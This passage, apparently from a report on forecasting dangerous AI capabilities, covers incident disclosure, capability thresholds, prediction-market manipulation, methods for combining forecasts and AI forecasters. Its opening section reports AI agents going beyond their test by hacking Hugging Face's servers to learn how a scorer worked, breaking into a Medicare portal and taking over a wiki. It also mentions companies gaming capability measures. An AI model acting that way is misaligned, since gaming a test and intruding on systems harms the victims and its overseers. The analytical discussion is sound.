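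OpenAI also seems to have been slow to notice a larger attack in July. It was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 700 agents that were supposed to work separately joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

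Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July. An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks before that, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until seven weeks after the notice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a detailed independent account of the Hugging Face attack, came out on 26 August, 46 days after the agents got in. OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

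In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Government testers can be more open about such incidents, at least when they run the tests themselves. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AI Security Institute itself disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations.

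### Forecasting events that nobody can see

Some forecasting questions had come close to these incidents. Open Philanthropy's list and the Forecasting Research Institute's study of proxy questions each included a question about AI systems that copy themselves. Neither question was about agents that break into another company's servers to cheat on a test, so even a good answer would have been of little use to Hugging Face. One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. She is only one forecaster, but she had unusually good access to evidence about AI agents.

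Secrecy can also lead organisers to score forecasts wrongly. Suppose that in the spring of 2026 an organiser had asked whether an AI agent would break into a government computer system by the end of June without being instructed to. Anyone settling that question from public sources on 1 July could have missed the Medicare breach and recorded "no". A forecaster who had said 5% would then have received a Brier score of 0.0025, where lower is better, and one who had said 40% a score of 0.16. With the correct answer, their scores are 0.9025 and 0.36, so the ranking reverses.

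A panel's organiser can wait several months before settling such questions and can correct the scores if new facts emerge. An exchange can't correct a mistake as easily, because it has already paid the wrong traders.

### Thresholds and disclosure rules

Companies reveal some of what they know through capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 policy has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones.

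Such policies sometimes produce public forecasts. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and 29 days later it released a model that it treated as High. Anthropic said in February 2025 that its next model might need stronger biological safeguards, and it switched them on when it released Claude Opus 4 three months later. One to three months' notice is useful, but it is short for a government that has to stockpile medicines. Each company decided for itself whether its forecast had come true. Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, which is weaker than finding that it had.

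Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to making forecasts like these. They define tiers of risk and estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. Companies send the estimates and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. If the office scored these estimates, it could build a valuable record of how well companies forecast their own models.

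California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public will see these incident reports only as anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

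Neither set of rules clearly covers the Medicare breach. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their models, but this victim was in Australia. California's definition of a critical incident generally requires an injury or a much greater danger. Even if a five-day limit had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 17 August, 59 days after the breach, because the five days start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. Companies would have to search their logs sooner to shorten the delay before they become aware of a breach.

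California's law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic has trained any model above the threshold, it would still have general duties under the law, but the duties tied to individual models might not apply to some of its most capable ones. A disclosure rule based on computation can become outdated as training gets more efficient.

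### Evaluators and panels with access

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that a company won't publish. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, but the evaluators could say whether anything important was missing. They said nothing was, apart from cases they describe in the text. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't tell whether those edits made it fairer or only gentler.

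On similar terms, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic said it had redacted most of the key evidence because publishing it could help other developers, but METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR saw the evidence but still could not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders would probably still disagree if Anthropic published everything.

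METR wants incident investigators to have more access than this. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

A sponsor could also show confidential test results to a panel of forecasters and publish only their combined probability. The intelligence agencies' classified market used secret information in a similar way. But even a single probability can reveal something about the results. If a panel's probability that a company will develop some capability within a year rises from 10% to 40% after a visit, the odds have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. Rivals can infer that the panel saw evidence it considered about six times as likely if the company will develop the capability in that time than if it won't. Publishing one figure for several companies together would hide whose results had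 changed it.

The table shows how each method could use these channels.

| Channel | Markets | Models | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threshold announcements | Can settle contracts on them | Can use past dates as data | Can forecast the next one |
| Reports to the EU's AI Office | Only published summaries | Officials could use them as data | Officials could consult cleared experts |
| Reports to California | Only public reports and totals | State analysts could use them as data | State officials could consult cleared experts |
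| Outside evaluators | Only published findings | Evaluators can fit trends to private data | Evaluators can give probabilities |
| Confidential panels | Only the published probability | Can use the probability as an input | Can see the evidence directly |

Expert panels can use confidential test results as well as published ones, which is a large advantage when the best evidence is secret. A public market can use only published information, unless insiders break the rules. A closed market inside a company or agency could also use confidential results, but it would have few traders.

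### Moving a market price

A company that wants to avoid a safeguard could try to push down the market price that would trigger it. Laboratory experiments on this kind of manipulation have had mixed results. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders an extra reward for raising the price, but it remained as accurate as before because the other traders knew about the bias and allowed for it. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) gave manipulators more money and a stronger motive, and found that they could ruin a market's accuracy and mislead people who relied on its prices.

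To test manipulation, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money exchange. The effect on prices had partly faded after 60 days but was still visible. Markets were harder to move when they had more traders or more volume, or when people could look up a probability elsewhere.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. Suppose a contract on a dangerous capability is worth 7 cents, and a company wants the price below a government's 5% warning threshold. The company offers to sell at 2 cents. It then loses an average of 5 cents per contract to buyers, or $50,000 on a million contracts. Traders who study the question carefully can earn that money, and their purchases push the price back up.

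The argument holds only if other traders know, or can find out, that the contract is worth 7 cents. If the best evidence is an unpublished test result, the manipulator may be the only trader who knows it. Other traders might take its sales as a sign that the test went well. And a company that expects a delayed release to cost it $10 million would consider $50,000 a small expense.

Moving the price could cost far less on thinly traded contracts. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective studied betting on the 2026 congressional races and found that, among markets with open orders and under $10,000 in trades, $100 would move the price by at least five cents in 69%. On Polymarket, about 400 accounts (1%) made 68% of the volume, and ten accounts made 17%. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the group, warns in its *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that bettors could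 manipulate prices to support a campaign without declaring it.

Concentrated betting is not evidence of manipulation, and the top 1% of traders had an even larger share, 83%, in 2024. Some of these traders may be good at forecasting, and Kalshi's heavy traders in 2024 seemed to be after profit. But one person can hold several accounts, so the real concentration could be higher. The experiments suggest that a busy market with plenty of public information can absorb a manipulator's bets, but a contract on a dangerous capability would probably lack both the trading and the information. Before dropping a safeguard, a government that used such a contract should look at the average price over several weeks and check who had been trading.

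### Experts with something to gain

Experts' interests can bias their forecasts in either direction. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors think its models are powerful, but also if regulators think they are harmless. A researcher whose grants depend on concern about AI may benefit from a more alarming forecast. On the LEAP panel, which includes employees of AI companies, the different groups of experts gave very similar forecasts in the first three rounds. This is mild evidence against a large bias from employment, although the groups could share a bias.

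Excluding everyone with an interest would also exclude many of the people who know most. If they stay, using the panel's median gives some protection against biased estimates. Suppose a panel has 16 disinterested members and four company employees who say 1% whatever they believe. If everyone else's estimate is higher, including the employees moves the median from midway between the eighth and ninth lowest of the 16 honest estimates to midway between the sixth and seventh, which is usually a small change. The median also discards most of what the employees know, so an organiser can publish their estimates separately to let readers see the gap and ask about it.

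Funders also have influence, mostly through the questions they pay for. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, paid for Cotra's timelines model and commissioned its own list of safety questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. RAND, which published their report, funds this work partly from philanthropic gifts and says its donors do not influence its findings. Evaluators can also depend on companies without taking their money, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

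Forecasters also have reputations to protect. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows in theory that people who want to seem well informed move their forecasts closer to what everyone already expects. In a contest where only the winner gains, they instead exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because an unusual forecast that comes true has fewer rivals for the prize. Moving towards the consensus is worse for early warning, since an expert with an alarming but unusual view may keep it to herself. Letting panel members answer anonymously should help, provided the organiser knows who they are and what interests they have.

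### Choosing what to measure

A statistical model applies fixed rules, but people choose those rules and may gain from a particular result. After METR published its chart of Anthropic's progress, dprkay (2026) redrew it with different sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data fairly well. If so, part of the improvement would be a one-off gain, which a forecaster shouldn't extend into the future. On OpenAI's loss record, gw complained that METR's main chart was "clickbaity" and that its report should have included the simplest explanation of the break, a backlog of research.

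Neither critic showed that METR had acted in bad faith. They could make these objections within days because METR had published its charts, whereas nobody can inspect a panel member's private reasoning. But outsiders could check only a small part of the analysis because of Anthropic's redactions.

Choosing a measure becomes more contentious when companies might have to obey limits based on it. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which is another form of the pretraining loss (*e* raised to the loss). He argued that learning to predict text is the simple process behind most of what AI can do. Under his proposal, companies could agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain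 in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

The proposal had support outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, of METR, calling perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on. He also quotes a colleague of hers who thought it a much better measure than computation, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation.

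Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. First, loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as GPT-4o and o3 showed. The table adds two more OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, as Faisal reports them.

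| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. 凤凰网 explains that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and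 says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Besides loss, he would track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit on perplexity might slow capability gains. Among models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a capability that would otherwise arrive in a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. That extra time could be enough to build a safeguard. But Ivanov doubts that the result would hold for those companies, especially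 because a limit would lead them to work harder on other ways to improve their models.

Both Pachocki and Kaplan work for companies that would have to obey any limit, so their interests don't give much reason to favour either. Kaplan's first objection is strong, and his loss figures match OpenAI's published record. His second objection also applies to his alternatives, because a company that wants a low capability score can test its model without the tools or extra attempts that would raise it. The auditors he proposes are therefore needed whichever measure companies choose.

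Pretraining loss is more useful as a warning than as a legal limit. A company knows the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning adds to the model's abilities, so publishing it then could give outsiders extra notice. They would have good reason to prepare if loss fell sharply, and should stay alert even if it stayed flat. A legal limit on loss would give companies a reason to distort the figure, and forecasters could then trust it less.

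## Combining forecasts, and AI systems as forecasters

An official preparing for a dangerous capability may have a market price, a statistical model's forecast and a panel's estimate that differ. Suppose they are 2%, 10% and 20%, and a safeguard is worth building if the probability is above 5%. The official needs to combine them into one number, and the formula used can determine whether the safeguard gets built.

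### Three forecasts and one threshold

The plain average is 10.7%, so the official builds the safeguard. Many forecasters prefer to average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50% and negative below it. The three forecasts have log-odds of −3.89, −2.20 and −1.39, which average −2.49. That converts back to a probability of 7.6%, which is still above the threshold.

After averaging, forecasters often push the result away from 50%, as Atanasov and colleagues did with their polls. Forecasters call this extremising, and they do it by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor such as 1.5. Here that gives log-odds of −3.74, or a probability of 2.3%, so the official drops the safeguard even though there is no new evidence about the danger.

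The two kinds of average can also lead to different decisions. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who forecast 1% and 10%. The plain average is 5.5% and the log-odds average is 3.2%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The plain average is less sensitive to a single very low forecast. If the market price in the first example were 0.1% instead of 2%, the plain average would hardly change, but the log-odds average would fall to 2.9%. A forecast of exactly zero, like the Ebola experts' forecast for Beni, would make the log-odds average zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

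### When to push a forecast further

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, by Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), explains why extremising can help. Near 0% or 100%, random errors have more room in one direction than the other, so they push a plain average towards 50%. Averaging log-odds arguably avoids this problem, so the problem can't justify extremising a log-odds average. The better reason for extremising is that forecasters may know different things.

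Suppose the base rate of some event is 1%, and two experts with separate evidence each say 5%. Each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by 5.2. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 27 and say 22%. If the experts had read the same report, the right answer would still be 5%. The usual correction would turn 5% into 1.2%, which is wrong in both cases.

It goes wrong because it moves the forecast away from 50%, when the experts' evidence moved them away from 1%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore define extremising as a move away from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, they count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% forecast, although 40% is closer to even odds. If b is the log-odds of the base rate, the correction becomes:

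corrected log-odds = b + 1.5 × (average log-odds − b)

The table applies this to the average of 7.6% from the first example.

| Base rate | Corrected forecast | Build the safeguard at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the usual correction) | 2.3% | No |
| 20% | 4.5% | No |
| 10% | 6.7% | Yes |
| 1% | 19% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 43% | Yes |

The correction cancels the safeguard only if the base rate is above 17%. For a rare danger, the usual version of the correction pushes the forecast in the wrong direction. But the better version requires a base rate, which nobody knows for a new capability, and choosing 1% instead of 0.1% changes the forecast by more than a factor of two. A commenter on Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) suggests asking well-calibrated people with no special knowledge for a quick estimate and using that as the starting point, which would take little effort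 to try.

Sevilla tested several formulas on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average of log-odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremising by a factor of about 1.5 lowered it to 0.111, and pushing the forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", lowered it to 0.106. Sevilla took both the 1.5 and the 36% from the questions he was scoring, which makes the results look better than they should. A base rate of 36% is also fairly close to 50%, so the test provides little evidence about rare events.

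Theory gives some support for moving the average forecast away from the base rate when the base rate is known. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, compared plain and adjusted averages with the estimate of someone who has all the forecasters' evidence. With three forecasters, a plain average achieves at least 52% of that person's improvement over the base rate, and the adjustment raises the guarantee to 60%. These are worst-case figures for estimates of quantities, and Sevilla extends the method to probabilities. If the forecasters all have the same evidence, it is best not to adjust the average. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information can even justify moving the average towards the base rate.

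The guarantees also assume that each extra forecaster adds less than the one before, which isn't always true of threats. One official may know that a group wants to make a pathogen, and another that a new AI model could help it. Neither fact alone changes a forecast much, but together they are alarming. A formula that combines only the two officials' probabilities can't account for this, so the officials have to tell each other what they know.

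Extremising is justified when forecasters have separate evidence and have been too cautious on many similar questions. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities rarely meet either condition. Traders, modellers and panel members mostly read the same published evaluations, and there are few past outcomes to show how far to extremise. A mistake would also be hard to detect from the Brier score, since lowering a forecast to 2.3% when the true probability is 7.6% worsens the expected score by only 0.003.

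### People and machines together

IARPA tested mixtures of human and machine forecasts in its *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, which ended in 2020. IARPA reports that the competition improved accuracy by 10% over people alone. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the systems, SAGE. Over eight months in 2019, 547 people forecast on SAGE, most of them with access to statistical models' predictions, while another 538 used a platform without models. On 398 questions, SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the other platform's best forecast. The competition's version of the score runs from 0 to 2.

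The models seem to have contributed little of this gain directly. When Benjamin and colleagues broke down the gain afterwards, SAGE's formula for combining human forecasts accounted for 31% of it, mainly because the formula extremised less. Adding SAGE's own participants brought the total to 97%, and including the models' forecasts in the average added the last 3%. SAGE's best forecast also drew on both groups of people, so it had about twice as many forecasters as its rival.

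The models may have helped indirectly. Skilled participants who saw a model's forecast did better than skilled participants on the other platform, though average participants did not. On questions with a data series, SAGE also gave a model the weight of eight average people, so the system had a usable forecast even when hardly anyone had answered.

Chakravorti and colleagues' 2026 study of mixed markets on scientific replication offers even less support for mixing. Trading took place in April 2023. Each AI agent bought contracts when a paper's features resembled those of an earlier study whose outcome it had learned from, and none of the agents were language models. For 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, the researchers also ran markets with people alone, so the closing prices of all three kinds of market can be compared.

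| | Agents alone | Mixed market | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims on the right side of 50% | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Brier score | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.244 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or beat both alternatives, but these figures don't support that. People alone did slightly better than the mixed market, which did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. With 15 claims, all these differences could be chance. On the full set of 30 claims, the mixed markets were right about 16 and the agents alone about 17.

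The agents may have had too much money. Each had $500 per market, while each person had $25, and the agents favoured successful replication for every claim. In psychology, people alone priced one study that failed to replicate at 17 cents, while the mixed market priced it at 57 cents. Deciding how much agents can bet in a market is the same problem as choosing weights in an average.

### ForecastBench

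Today's AI forecasters are language models that search for information, reason about a question in words and give a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main test of their skill, ForecastBench. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For these, forecasters can see the crowd's probability from ten days before the forecasts are due. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

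index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. For the human comparison, 39 superforecasters answered questions once, in July 2024.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI system, claimed that the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar view in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions.

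The institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters differed in overall accuracy and got a p-value of 0.41. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values this high mean that the test did not detect a difference, which doesn't show that the forecasters are equally good. The institute says its results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much. It also warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

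Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the novel problems that decision-makers face. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but both points are fair.

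Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though individual professionals still took the top four places. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as saying its professionals had won every season "by a large margin", but that is no longer true.

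### Scores against the market price

A forecaster can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting the displayed price would earn an index of 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Their apparent skill on market questions therefore came almost entirely from the price, though they lack the tools that the leading entries use.

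In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored no better than an entry that copied the market price it was shown. A stricter test covered 527 entries with enough resolved questions. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. He describes the result as losing to the price they were shown, but the stricter test uses the newer price from the day forecasts were due. That price had a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the displayed price, so an entry that copied the displayed price exactly would have scored slightly worse than the market.

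Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Other people had singled them out before the analysis, which is a reason to test them alone, and both beat the market when tested that way. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a forecasting company, finds that models still added little information to the market price after two years of improvement, while the superforecasters added far more. The preprint predates the July results and also relies on the single human round.

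Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions but relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have scored only 0.006 worse, so this is little evidence of better judgment.

An AI system whose forecasts are close to market prices may still be useful on questions with no market. But the baseline models' scores when they weren't given market prices are a reason to test a system without those prices before relying on it, especially for questions about dangerous capabilities, which usually have no liquid market.

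### AI forecasts of AI progress

Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that techniques that work in other fields seem to fail on AI. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize) by the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November.

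One such surprise proves little by itself, but expert panels had made the same kind of error for years. If AI forecasters learn from the same reports and past forecasts as the panels, averaging the two won't correct the error, and extremising the average (moving it further from 50%) would make it worse.

AI forecasters seem to have no published track record on dangerous capabilities. The nearest evidence concerns conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be *if* a model passed a certain test. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Planning for dangerous capabilities depends heavily on such questions, and human panels may not answer them well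 either.

### What cheap forecasts change

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he doubted that AI could compete. He describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, sometimes misapply probability and can't read some web pages.

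Expert panels could gain the most from AI systems. An organiser who now asks a few questions a month could have an AI system answer hundreds every day and call on the experts when an answer changes sharply. The system could check whether members' short-term and long-term forecasts are consistent, which would have caught the LEAP panel's odd forecasts for the time horizon. It could also screen thousands of possible proxy questions. But members who consult the same system may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement less informative.

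Modellers could use AI systems to collect data and to notice news that isn't reflected in a fitted trend line, such as a change in how a company trains its models. For SAGE's automated models, a new data source sometimes came with only a couple of hours' notice, which was too little time to build a specialised model. A current AI system might be able to build one in that time, though someone would still have to check its choices.

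AI traders could keep prediction market prices up to date on contracts that attract too little money for people to spend time studying them, such as those on individual House districts. They could also spread a misleading price. If a company pushed down the price of a thinly traded contract and AI forecasters treated that price as evidence, they would lower their forecasts, and other traders might mistake those forecasts for independent confirmation of the price.

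The same problem can distort a combined forecast. Suppose the official with forecasts of 2%, 10% and 20% adds three AI systems, which all start from the market price and forecast 3%. The log-odds average falls from 7.6% to 4.8%, just below the threshold, because it now in effect includes the market four times. The official should ask what each system read and group forecasts that share a source before averaging.

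Adding more AI forecasts also has quickly diminishing returns. If the errors of 100 equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. Adding weak forecasters can even make the combined forecast less accurate. In the Metaculus test, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, but a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.
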